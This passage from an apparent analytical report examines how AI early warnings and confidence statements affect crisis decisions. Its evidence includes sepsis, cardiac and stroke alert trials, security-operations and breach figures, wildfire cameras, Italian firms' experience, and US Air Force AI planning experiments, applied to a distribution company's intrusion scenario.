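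Giving both the number and the word works better than giving the word alone. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public in 24 countries to interpret sentences from the UN climate panel's reports. Readers took the verbal terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists had intended. When a numerical range appeared next to each term, their interpretations moved closer to the intended meaning. These were ordinary readers with no deadline, but Kent's experience suggests that experts have the same difficulty.

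The likelihood of an event is separate from the quality of the evidence. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and we can be very confident in that figure. The 47% chance of an intrusion after the analyst's check is almost as high, but the evidence for it is much weaker. PHIA's analysts therefore add a rating of high, moderate or low confidence, based on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is.

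The company's 47% depends on the assumption that one in 200 unusual episodes is a real intrusion. If the true rate is half that, the probability after the check is 31%. If it is double that, the probability is 65%. The company's threshold for a shutdown was 37.5% before it took any precaution, so at 31% the shutdown would cost more than it saved, even if the intruder could still cause the whole loss.

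If the head of warehousing has to decide immediately, she should still use the 47%, because it is the best estimate she has. The confidence rating helps her decide whether to wait for more evidence. Low confidence means a further check could easily change the estimate, so she should ask for one if there is time.

A bare label such as "low confidence" may cause as much confusion as it removes. A research note from the US National Intelligence University reports that the factors behind confidence and likelihood overlap and that American agencies define confidence levels differently, so both analysts and readers are unsure what the label means. PHIA's solution is to attach a statement giving the source of the doubt and, where possible, how to reduce it. An executive learns more from "47%, but anywhere from 31% to 65%, because we have had few intrusions to learn from" than from any label.

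### When a language model states its confidence

A company may use a language model to read the logs and write the summary, which might end with "I am 90% confident that this is an intrusion". That figure is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 statements it makes with 90% confidence are true.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), by Miao Xiong and colleagues, asked several models to state their confidence in their answers and found that they tended to be overconfident. More capable models did better, though still not well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4's internal probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions before OpenAI trained it to be a helpful assistant, but much less closely afterwards.

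Readers also misjudge how reliable an AI's answers are. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

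Plain statements of doubt can help too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

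Developers have since replaced the models in these studies with much more capable ones, which may be better calibrated. A company can check its own model's calibration by recording the confidence figure for each alert and comparing it with the outcome. If the model has rated 50 alerts at 90%, about 45 of them should have been real. The company cannot do this for predictions about rare crises, because it will never have 50 of them.

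Until the company has such a record, it should leave the model's stated confidence out of the briefing and instead give the share of similar past alerts that proved real. The model's summary also doesn't count as a second source if it is based only on the log entries that triggered the alert.

### A one-page briefing for the distribution company

Suppose the intruder gets in at 02:00. The IT duty manager suspends remote logins and disconnects the backups. Under the company's escalation rule, the head of warehousing then answers the phone just before 02:50. She could receive a page like this one, without the right-hand column.

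| Item | Entry at 02:50 | Support for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision needed | Shut down the order system, or keep it running under the present restrictions | Practice alone |
| Who decides | You. The chief operating officer has not answered | Case histories |
| Observed | A purchasing account logged in overnight and copied files from two servers. It could also reach the backups | Case histories |
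| Inferred | Someone outside the company is using the account and may encrypt our files | Case histories |
| Probability | 47%, a realistic possibility. It could be 31% to 65%, because we have had few intrusions to learn from | Experiments and calculation |
| Independent checks | A separate tool found suspicious activity on the computer. We have not reached the account's owner | Calculation and the Turing exercise |
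| Unknown | Whether the restrictions have shut the intruder out. Not yet assessed | Practice alone |
| Time left | Encryption could start at about 06:00, or sooner. A shutdown takes an hour, so decide by 05:00 | Calculation |
| Option 1: keep the restrictions | 200,000, already committed. We can lift them at any time | Calculation for cost, practice alone for reversibility |
| Option 2: shut down | 1.5 million. We can reconnect in the morning but cannot undo missed deliveries | Calculation for cost, practice alone for reversibility |
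| Next update | 03:10, or at once if we see new activity | Practice alone |

The decision comes first so that the leader knows what the rest of the information is for. The Cabinet Office's manual similarly requires COBR papers to make clear any decision ministers need to take and its benefits, disadvantages and risks. The line about who decides has somewhat better support. Heathrow closed quickly because its chief operating officer knew he had the authority, while in Kerr County the forecasters struggled to reach anyone who could act.

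Mixing observation with inference has contributed to serious failures. Hughes and colleagues recall the Butler Review of 2004, which found that several key British judgements before the Iraq war did not properly reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence. The crew of the USS Vincennes acted on a report that the ship's own data contradicted. Putting observation and inference on separate lines would at least let the head of warehousing see that nobody has yet confirmed an outsider is involved, though neither case proves that doing so would have changed the outcome.

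The line on independent checks has the strongest theoretical basis, because the second tool's finding raises the probability from 8.3% to 47%. It also provides what officials in the Turing exercise demanded most consistently. The line includes a check that nobody has made, a two-minute call to the account's owner, because that call might settle the matter.

Many things are unknown at 02:50, but a long list would be little help. The page should state the unknown most likely to change the decision, which is whether the intruder still has a way in. At a 47% probability, a shutdown is worth the 1.5 million it costs only if it would prevent a loss of more than about 3.2 million. She should therefore keep the order system running if the restrictions already protect more than about a fifth of the 4 million at risk, and shut it down if they have failed completely. The analyst should next find out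 whether the intruder still has access. Official planning advice also supports stating the gaps. The Government Communication Service's *Crisis Comms Planning Guide* has departments record what they know about a risk, what remains unknown and when they last updated the plan. No experiment described here tested whether a list of unknowns improves an executive's decision.

At 02:50 she has 130 minutes before the shutdown option closes, so she seems to have time for a 20-minute investigation. But the 06:00 estimate is a guess about a person who may change plans. The words "or sooner" are meant to keep her from treating 05:00 as a guarantee.

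She should also look for options the page leaves out. The company might be able to disconnect only the warehouses that the purchasing account can reach, and she is better placed than the analyst to estimate what the company would lose by doing so. Before reading the page, she should estimate how long the pharmacies could manage, so that the page doesn't anchor her estimate.

The page omits the software's name, its overall accuracy and the details of its training, which belong in the annex for anyone who asks. Some experimental evidence also supports keeping to one page. Steyvers and colleagues found that extra length made readers more confident without making the answers more accurate.

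Setting a fixed time for the next update is supported only by practice, but it takes almost no effort and lets the analyst work for 20 minutes without interruption. The analyst should begin the 03:10 update with what has changed and why, as PHIA's standards require of intelligence assessments. If the probability has dropped from 47% to 20%, the leader needs to know whether the account's owner has explained the login or someone has corrected an arithmetic error.

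The company should keep every version of the page with a log of what she decided, her reasons, the options she rejected, who had to act, and the time. JESIP sets much the same minimum for emergency services and points out that legal cases often depend on such records. The 02:50 page would also be her best protection against being judged in hindsight, because anyone reviewing her decision later could see that the chance of an intrusion was 47% when she made it.

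## Whether AI early warning shortens decisions in practice

The distribution company's timeline was based on the assumption that an earlier alert would not change how long people took to pass the problem on and decide what to do. Most of the good field measurements for testing this come from hospitals. Hospitals record when a patient arrives, when a doctor orders a drug and when a nurse gives it. Some have also switched AI alerts on for randomly chosen patients, shifts or departments, so the patients treated with and without alerts are likely to be similar in other ways.

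Even in medicine, few studies test the effects of AI warnings in practice. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts, found only three that examined patient outcomes rather than just the software's accuracy.

### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

In sepsis, an infection and the body's reaction to it cause organs to fail. Early antibiotics reduce the risk of death, so researchers usually measure how long patients wait for them.

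*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at an emergency department in Cleveland that randomly assigned adults to standard care with or without an AI alert. The alert put a flag in the patient's record and notified the department's pharmacist. According to Case Western Reserve University, the software also generated alerts for patients in standard care, but staff could not see them. Among the 598 patients in the analysis, the median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. If the alert had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 25.

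The 42 minutes may reflect both earlier detection and a faster decision, because the trial measured time from the patient's arrival, not from the alert. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the alert from that of the pharmacist, who may have prompted a doctor or got the drug ready. A quarter of patients with the alert still waited more than 4.7 hours, compared with more than 5.5 hours for the slowest quarter in standard care.

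Patients with the alert spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others. Hospital Healthcare reports that deaths in hospital and length of stay did not differ significantly. Doctors did not use more antibiotics overall, so they do not seem to have become faster by treating everyone who might be ill.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine studies of AI systems in live use, including a trial at a Thai hospital. Emergency staff there saw machine-learning alerts on a shared display during some shifts and a conventional alert based on fixed rules during others. The median time from triage to antibiotics was 46 minutes for the 256 patients with the AI alert and 50 minutes for the 318 with the conventional one. *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*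 notes that this difference was not statistically significant.

Yet the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, and the share within three hours from 89.0% to 94.5%. The typical patient was already getting antibiotics in under an hour, and the AI alert seems to have helped mainly patients who would have waited longer. A hospital that looked only at the median would miss most of that gain. In *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern with an AI system for routing ambulances, which left median journey times about the same but reduced extreme delays for patients with fever or breathing problems.

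Because both groups in the Thai trial had an alert, the result measures what machine learning added to a simple rule. Either kind of alert may save more than four minutes compared with no alert. Taj and colleagues also had some concerns about bias. Staff knew which shifts had the AI display, and the groups were of unequal size.

#### A trial that found no effect

*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports on an alert for children at high risk of septic shock, in which blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Four children's emergency departments turned on the system one at a time, in random order. It checked each child's record at arrival and again after two hours to identify children at high risk who were not yet in shock. Of 200,354 visits, 1,331 involved suspected sepsis and met the criteria for analysis.

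Staff gave 39.0% of children antibiotics and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour of suspecting sepsis when the alert was on, and 38.9% when it was off. Antibiotics did not come measurably sooner, and no fewer children went into shock. But staff described the alert as valuable and unobtrusive, and the departments were still using it six months after the trial. A company that surveys its analysts about a new monitoring system could get similarly favorable answers even if the system saved no time.

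The trial's margin of error was wide, so it could not rule out a substantial benefit or a substantial harm from the alert. The main result also measured time from when staff suspected sepsis, so it would not have counted any gain from the alert making them suspect it sooner. But earlier suspicion should have prevented some cases of shock, and there was no sign that it did.

Older scoring systems can fail in the same way. *The Ramathibodi early warning score as a sepsis screening tool* (Suttapanit, Dangprasert and colleagues, 2022) found that a score without machine learning did not lead to earlier antibiotic treatment at another Thai emergency department.

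### Heart attacks and strokes

AI alerts have saved time more consistently where a scan or electrocardiogram can identify the problem and a specialist team already knows how to respond. Doctors treat the most urgent kind of heart attack by using a small balloon to reopen a blocked artery in the heart. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes ARISE, a Taiwanese trial that tested AI alerts based on electrocardiograms in 43,234 patients. For emergency department patients, the median time from arrival to balloon treatment was 82 minutes with the alerts and 96 minutes without them.

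The slowest cases improved by much more than 14 minutes. According to *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*, a quarter of patients waited more than 137 minutes in the control group, compared with more than 89.5 minutes in the AI group. The review also notes that the timed comparison included only 77 patients with the alerts and 68 without, although the trial was very large. The researchers also did not analyse all patients in the groups to which they had been assigned, which may have favoured the AI.

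*An Artificial Intelligence-Based Alarm Strategy Facilitates Management of Acute Myocardial Infarction* measured the time between a heart attack patient's electrocardiogram and the call for the team that opens arteries, which is very close to timing a single decision. The median fell from six minutes to four after the hospital introduced an AI alarm. This was a before-and-after comparison of 57 patients with 32, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. If the same reduction applied in ARISE, it would explain only a small part of the 14 minutes. The rest could have come from patients whose heart attack a busy doctor would have recognised late.

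When a stroke is caused by a blocked large artery in the brain, AI software can examine the scan and alert the stroke team by phone. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, a randomised trial with 243 treated patients, the procedure to remove the clot started 11 minutes earlier with the software. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* summarises a before-and-after study of 262 patients, which found a 15-minute reduction at a specialist centre and a 37-minute reduction in the time smaller hospitals took to transfer patients there. Transfers may have more waiting to remove because two hospitals must agree, and the alert can reach staff at both at once.

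These alerts are also far more reliable than the distribution company's, of which only 8.3% were real. In ARISE, 89.5% of positive results were correct, and the alarm in the before-and-after study had a precision of 93.2%. A cardiologist can start acting on such an alert right away, but the company's analysts have to check theirs first, which uses up some of the time that early detection saved.

### The 1.85-hour difference at Johns Hopkins

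The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a machine-learning sepsis alert that Johns Hopkins introduced at five hospitals. In the largest TREWS study, which Taj and colleagues include in their review, the system monitored 590,736 patients. The analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before anyone had started antibiotics. After adjustment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a doctor or other senior clinician confirmed within three hours.

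The best-known figure for time saved comes from a companion study of 469,419 hospital visits, *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021). The study found that the median time from an alert to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours than when they dismissed it or did not evaluate it.

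Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the difference does not measure the time the alert saved. The difference is between clinicians who agreed with the alert promptly and those who did not. Clinicians confirm an alert by recording that the patient has sepsis, and a doctor who believes that will usually order antibiotics at about the same time, whatever led to the belief.

Treatment can come much sooner after confirmed alerts than after dismissed ones even when the alerts have no effect. Suppose the software flags 100 patients with sepsis but doesn't change how soon any of them is treated. Sixty have obvious symptoms, and their doctors order antibiotics after an hour. The other 40 look as if they have something else, and their doctors take three hours to be sure it's sepsis. If doctors promptly confirm the first 60 alerts and dismiss the other 40, antibiotics will come two hours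 sooner after a confirmed alert.

Confounding probably affected the Johns Hopkins results. Henry and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct alert when the patient lacked key symptoms of sepsis, and during evening and night shifts. The researchers adjusted their estimate for differences between patients, but only for those in the records, and a doctor at the bedside may have noticed things that were never recorded. Taj and colleagues rated the mortality study's risk of bias as serious for much the same reason.

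The companion study also compared patients whose alert a clinician evaluated within three hours, whatever the clinician concluded, with all other patients who had an alert. This comparison depends less on whether the doctor already believed the patient had sepsis, and the difference shrank to 1.12 hours. That difference still doesn't measure the alert's effect, because staff who have time to answer alerts probably also have time to treat patients quickly. Suchi Saria, one of the study's senior authors, is affiliated with Bayesian Health, a company that markets the technology.

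#### How long the alerts waited

Henry and colleagues' records show how long someone with authority took to evaluate an alert, which is close to decision time. Of 31,591 visits with an alert, clinicians entered an evaluation within an hour in 53% and within three hours in 73%. In 11% they never entered one. Some clinicians will have decided before entering an evaluation, so the true delays may be shorter.

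Even so, nearly half of the alerts had no recorded response after an hour, although the hospitals had designed the system to fit the staff's normal work. Response rates for earlier systems were generally lower, ranging from 6% to 45% of alerts. Clinicians were less likely to evaluate patients with sepsis promptly when there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which is consistent with staff tiring of alerts. Clinicians who had recently used the system were about 22% more likely to respond promptly. This may mean that practice helps, or that clinicians who are keen on the system both use it more and answer more alerts.

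### Fewer deaths, but no clear gain in speed

Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, examined 164,761 admissions at three Korean hospitals before and after the hospitals introduced DeepCARS, the system that identified the high-risk patients Jang and colleagues had followed elsewhere. None of the hospitals had a team that went to deteriorating patients on the wards. The software displayed an alert to nurses and doctors when a patient's score reached 90, but they did not have to respond in any particular way.

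After an alert, doctors stepped up antibiotic treatment an average of 2.6 hours sooner than before. The margin of error ran from about 11 hours sooner to five hours later, so the real effect is very uncertain. Patients received critical care 16.3 hours sooner, with a margin from 33 hours sooner to one hour later. That result is more suggestive, but it was also not statistically significant.

The researchers used records from before the hospitals had the system to work out when it would have issued an alert. This is a much better comparison than the one at Johns Hopkins, because it compares patients whose alerts staff could see with earlier patients who would have triggered one. But the timing analysis included only patients who eventually received the response being timed. If the alerts led staff to treat some patients who would previously have gone untreated, the analysis had no earlier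 delay to compare with theirs.

Cardiac arrests on the wards fell by 21% and deaths in hospital by 15%. If the alerts saved lives, staff must have acted differently, perhaps by watching flagged patients more closely, which neither time would measure. Alternatively, care may have improved for unrelated reasons between 2022 and 2025. The main analysis did not adjust for the year, although deaths were still lower when the researchers compared similar patients from the same hospital and year. Four of the nine authors work for Vuno, the company that makes DeepCARS.

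*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger test now under way, in which four larger Korean hospitals adopted the system in random order. The team plans to measure the time from the first alert to an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Recruitment ended in March 2026, and the team expects the main results in 2027. The alerts again require no set response, and the precedent is discouraging, since displaying AI risk estimates did not improve patients' outcomes in CoMET, an earlier randomised trial.

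### Alerts that bring someone to the bedside

Some hospitals have removed the step in which a person notices the alert and decides whether to call for help. *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* (Na, Ko and colleagues, 2021) describes such a change at a large hospital in Seoul. Ward staff used to telephone an emergency team when they were worried about a patient. From August 2016, software added up a score from the patient's vital signs and texted the team to come whenever the score reached 7. The software used fixed rules and no machine learning.

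The median time from the first abnormal sign to the call-out fell from 60 minutes to 34. Some delay remained even though the call was automatic, because the clock started when any one sign crossed its limit, and the total score could take longer to reach 7. Staff also had to measure and record the vital signs before the software could calculate the score.

Part of the improvement may reflect a difference in which patients the study included. Before the change, it could include only patients for whom somebody had phoned the team. Afterwards it also included patients found by the software, who were slightly less ill on average. The automatic calls also led to more visits in which the team gave only advice (37.5%, compared with 13.4% before). A hospital may find that increase acceptable for a visit by a doctor.

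Who receives the alert can matter as much as how early it comes. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* (Westphal, Pereira and colleagues, 2018) followed ten years of changes at a Brazilian hospital, again without AI. The median time from triage to diagnosis fell from 19 hours and 20 minutes to 12 hours and 40 minutes when staff checked patients systematically by hand, though that change could have been due to chance. It fell to 2 hours and 10 minutes once the system automatically alerted the hospital's telephone operators, who passed the alerts on. The fall is striking, although the hospital treated only 637 patients with sepsis over the decade and surely changed in other ways.

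Results from two AI systems in the United States suggest that the response of the person who receives an alert also matters. At two emergency departments using COMPOSER, nurses received the alerts and recorded what they intended to do. Taj and colleagues report that antibiotics came sooner only after alerts where the nurse intended to tell a doctor immediately. This comparison has the same weakness as the Johns Hopkins one, because nurses presumably hurried for the patients who looked worst. In a 19-hospital programme, specially trained nurses reviewed risk scores remotely and contacted emergency teams on site. Deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower than at hospitals that had not yet joined. Kim, Yoo and their co-authors point out that the programme also involved a large increase in staff, so the difference cannot all be attributed to the software.

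Another study design comes closer to measuring the combined effect of an alert and the response to it. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a study of the Epic Deterioration Index in which a score above a threshold led to a short meeting between the nurse and the doctor. Patients just above and just below the threshold are nearly identical, but only those above it get the meeting. At the threshold, the alert and meeting reduced the share of patients who needed a higher level of care by 10.4 percentage points. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, and it measures patient outcomes rather than how quickly staff acted.

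### Computer security

Nearly all published figures on security response times come from companies that sell the products. One of the more careful studies is *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), by James Bono, Justin Grana and Alec Xu of Microsoft. They used records from live security work and found that adopting Microsoft's generative AI assistant was associated with a 30% reduction in the average time to resolve an incident. They acknowledged that they could not rule out other causes. An organisation that buys an AI assistant may also be hiring analysts or improving its procedures.

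The study timed how long incidents stayed open, but most incidents never reach an executive. The assistant helps an analyst investigate an alert that already exists, so it affects triage more than detection. At the distribution company, triage takes 20 of the 165 minutes between intrusion and decision. Cutting triage time by 30% with AI would save six minutes, or less than 4% of the total.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that organisations took an average of 241 days to identify and contain a breach, and that those using AI and automation extensively in security took 80 days less than those using none. IBM sells such tools, and the companies that chose to buy them probably also have bigger security teams and better records of what is on their networks than those that did not. The figures cover only organisations that had suffered a breach, so they leave out intrusions that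 AI helped to stop before any data got out.

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 11 days in the attacks it investigated in 2024, up from 10 the year before. This figure is far below IBM's partly because it covers only the time until detection, while IBM's runs until containment. Mandiant also reports a median, while IBM reports an average, which a few breaches that stay hidden for years can raise considerably. The small rise does not show that AI failed to help, since attackers also change their methods and Mandiant's clients differ from year to year. Claims that AI has cut "response time" are hard to assess without knowing when measurement started and stopped and whose incidents were counted.

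None of these figures separately measures the time spent on the decision that the head of warehousing faces. A 241-day breach may include months before anyone knew about it, an hour of executives arguing over a shutdown, and weeks of repairs, so halving the time spent arguing would not noticeably change the total.

### Wildfire cameras

In Arizona, AI detected wildfires an average of about 45 minutes before emergency calls, and one Californian network found more than 900 fires first in a year. Both figures measure detection rather than decision time. The Californian figure also doesn't show how often the AI was first, because it leaves out the fires that callers reported first. The AI would have been first about 30% of the time if callers were first to report another 2,100 fires that the cameras could have seen, but about 90% of the time if callers were first for only 100.

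Neither figure measures when a crew was dispatched. If analysts take ten minutes of a 45-minute lead to check the image before they telephone anyone, a dispatcher who trusts the camera can send a crew up to 35 minutes sooner. But if the dispatcher waits for a caller to confirm the smoke, the crew will leave no sooner than before, and the agency could still truthfully report that AI had spotted the fire 45 minutes early.

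A fire service could compare dispatch times for fires that cameras found first with those for fires that callers reported first, but the two groups would differ. Cameras probably have their biggest advantage over callers in remote country, where few people are around to notice smoke and crews have further to travel. Introducing cameras in randomly chosen districts, as hospitals have done with alerts, would allow a fairer comparison.

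### Ten Italian companies

lo Conte, Sancetta and Antonini (2025), in *Rethinking Business Continuity*, come closest to the distribution company's situation. They studied ten medium-sized and large Italian firms that had used AI in crises between 2020 and 2024, in fields including energy, healthcare, logistics and finance. They interviewed executives, data scientists and crisis managers, and read internal documents. At three firms they could also watch staff at work in simulations or reviews and examine logs of how people had used the AI.

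In two firms, one facing a cyberattack or similar security crisis and the other a logistics crisis, "blind trust in AI dashboards" delayed human intervention and slowed recovery. At a utility, the AI wrongly predicted which areas would flood because its training data lacked recent terrain data, and the company sent out too few people. Elsewhere, staff corrected the software. Operators at an energy company noticed that the AI underestimated demand during politically driven surges and overrode it. Emergency staff at a healthcare organisation routinely changed the AI's recommendations about which patients to treat first.

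These accounts suggest that an early warning system could delay a decision. People who expect the dashboard to show when something is wrong may wait for an alert, even as other evidence mounts. Measuring decision time from the first alert would miss the delay caused by this automation bias.

Lo Conte and colleagues did not measure decision times, so their study cannot show whether AI made these firms faster or slower on balance. Every firm used AI, so there were no similar firms without it for comparison. Interviewees also knew how each crisis had ended, and hindsight may have affected which cases they remembered as blind trust. The researchers conclude that firms respond faster when staff actively question the AI, but they base this on participants' own judgement of speed.

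Interviews are still useful for finding things that nobody thought to time. In several firms, it was unclear who was responsible when the AI was wrong, because technical teams owned the system and business units made the decisions. Some staff feared blame if they challenged the AI. Three firms required both the system and a person to approve any high-impact AI decision. This presumably prevents some mistakes and adds some delay. Researchers could use logs from firms like these to measure both effects.

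### What was timed, and what the alert set off

| Setting | Clock starts | Clock stops | Response tied to the alert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, Cleveland | Arrival | Antibiotics | Automatic notice to a pharmacist | 42 minutes sooner |
| Sepsis, Thailand | Triage | Antibiotics | None beyond a shared display | 4 minutes sooner, possibly chance |
| Septic shock in children | Suspicion of sepsis | Treatment within an hour | None beyond advice to staff | No change |
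| Korean wards | Alert | Stepped-up antibiotics | None required | 2.6 hours sooner, possibly chance |
| Heart attack, Taiwan | Arrival | Artery reopened | Established emergency procedure | 14 minutes sooner |
| Stroke | Arrival | Start of clot removal | Phone alert to the stroke team | 11 minutes sooner |
| Emergency team, Seoul (no AI) | First abnormal sign | Team called out | Automatic call-out | 26 minutes sooner |
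| Security incidents (Microsoft) | Incident opened | Incident resolved | None, AI assists the analyst | 30% shorter |
| Data breaches (IBM) | Breach | Containment | Varies by company | 80 days shorter |
| Wildfire, Arizona | AI detection | First emergency call | Human check, then a phone call | 45 minutes' advantage |
| Italian firms | Not timed | Not timed | Varies by company | Unknown |

In medicine, alerts most clearly saved time when they went straight to a person with a known job to do. When they only appeared on a screen, the typical wait changed little or the result was too uncertain to tell. Similarly, in Bangladesh, agreeing the payments beforehand saved far more time than a better forecast could have.

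The pattern does not prove that a fixed response saves the time. Heart attacks and strokes also have more reliable alerts, an obvious treatment and a team on call, any of which could explain the better results. The Seoul and Brazilian hospitals compared one period with another. None of these studies randomly assigned staff to receive the same AI alert with or without a fixed response. A hospital could run that trial fairly easily, and it would be more informative than another comparison of an alert with no alert.

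The medical results also apply only partly to executives. When a sepsis alert is wrong, giving the patient antibiotics usually does modest harm, so doctors can follow a rule of treating first. A similar rule would suit the company's cheaper precaution but not its shutdown, and no study in the table timed a decision as costly as a shutdown.

The company could start to fill this gap with its own records. For each serious alert, it would note when the alert appeared, when the analyst finished the check, when someone with authority answered the phone and when that person decided. It would add the likely start of the intrusion later. It should record the slowest cases as well as the median, since the Thai and Taiwanese trials suggest that most of the benefit of an alert may come in those cases. It will have too few shutdown decisions to compare, but within a few months it will have handled enough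 ordinary alerts to see whether they are going unanswered.

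## What exercises show about human judgement

The distribution company will never have enough real shutdowns to compare, but it can simulate them in exercises. The organisers write the scenario, decide what the players know and can repeat the exercise with another group. Several large exercises in recent years have involved AI, and in some of them people and software worked on the same problem.

Some exercises score what the players do, preferably against a standard set beforehand. Others let the players work through the crisis and then collect their views on what went wrong. Scoring can show who did better on the chosen problems, but it takes many attempts. If five executive teams all spot a planted mistake, the share of such teams that would spot it could still be as low as 55%, since at that rate all five would succeed about one time in 20. Collecting lessons can work with a single attempt,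 since one failed call is enough to reveal a wrong number on the contact list. However, players will find only the problems that the scenario exposes, and their opinions cannot show that a remedy would work.

### The US Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of scored experiments in Las Vegas on battle management, which includes deciding which aircraft and weapons to send where. Seven teams of developers, six of them from companies, built AI tools for each of the two later rounds.

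The second round covered one narrow task, choosing the best available weapon to destroy a target that someone had already identified. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as crews working without it. After two weeks of development, its accuracy was about the same as theirs. Henley, who works in public affairs for the Air Force wing involved, describes these results as initial.

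Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A crew handling all 20 problems in that hour would have three minutes for each, which is 0.6 seconds per option if they tried to read them all. In practice, the software would have to rank the options, and the crew would choose from the few at the top. The ranking would then matter more than the number of options, but Henley gives no figures on its quality.

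One tool had a fault that a single adjustment to its algorithm would have fixed, raising the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. At least two-thirds of its invalid recommendations therefore had the same cause. Henley does not explain who found the fault, but in a real operation, finding and fixing it would probably take two people. An operator who knows the weapons can recognise and reject a bad recommendation, but may think it is a one-off. A developer can correct the algorithm only if somebody has kept the rejected recommendations and passed them on.

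A spot check would reveal that something was wrong. If 30% of recommendations are invalid, a random sample of ten will contain at least one bad one 97% of the time. But the checker must be able to recognise it without the software's help, and in this experiment people working alone were about as accurate as the tools. At the distribution company, the analyst could note the reason for dismissing each false alarm and send the list to the supplier every month, because nobody will have time to look for a common cause during an intrusion.

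#### Plans in under a minute

In the third round, operators from the US, Canada and the UK had to devise whole plans, known in the armed forces as courses of action. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged, and protecting a disabled, drifting ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI systems produced plans in under a minute, and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

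These figures compare the best tool with the human crews overall. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* gives scores for the other tools or for the best human crew. If the crews' scores ranged from 25% to 75%, for example, the best crew would have trailed the best tool by 22 percentage points rather than 49. A commander who has to buy a tool before knowing which is best would also want to see the tools' average score.

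Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave Breaking Defense several more reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training and put them under stress. Participants had an hour to solve problems that combined air operations with areas such as space and electronic warfare. Most had experience only in air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training who had never dealt with electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of background, but people often forgot or misremembered it under pressure, while the software, Ohlund said, does not forget.

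Before the exercise began, people at the company behind the best tool had also prepared its background material by standardising the data, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance. A crew might also have forgotten less if someone had condensed its briefing into a single table. The lesson for the distribution company is to prepare well before an intrusion by listing which warehouses depend on which servers, in a form that both the software and the head of warehousing can use.

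The experiment timed how long it took to make options, and a commander still has to choose one, so the result does not show that AI makes these decisions 19 times faster. Making options is one of the 13 steps Ohlund's team lists for producing an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. At the distribution company, deliberation takes 45 of the 165 minutes between intrusion and decision. If devising options takes 19 of those minutes and software does it in one, the total falls to 147 minutes, a saving of about 11%. If the managers then spend ten minutes checking options they did not think of themselves, the saving drops to eight minutes.

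#### Who checks a plan that is usually right

The Air Force says it wants a person to decide with the software's help, but the published results also leave out that arrangement. Henley gives the share of viable plans for machines and for people, but no figure for the plans that people chose after seeing the machine's suggestions. The Air Force may have such figures, because the second round compared crews with and without the software.

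The value of a human check would depend on how well people recognise bad plans, which is a different skill from making good ones. Suppose the software produces 100 plans, three of them unworkable, and a reviewer correctly judges 90% of the good plans and 90% of the bad ones. On average, the reviewer will approve about 87 good plans and 0.3 bad ones, reducing the share of bad plans from 3% to about 0.3% of those approved. The reviewer will also reject about ten good plans, which matters little if another plan is available within a minute. If the reviewer is right only 60% of the time, about 2% of the approved plans will be bad and nearly 39 good ones will be rejected.

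As with a second check on an alert, the reviewer needs evidence that the software doesn't have. If both rely on the same wrong spreadsheet, the reviewer will approve the plans that fail because of that error.

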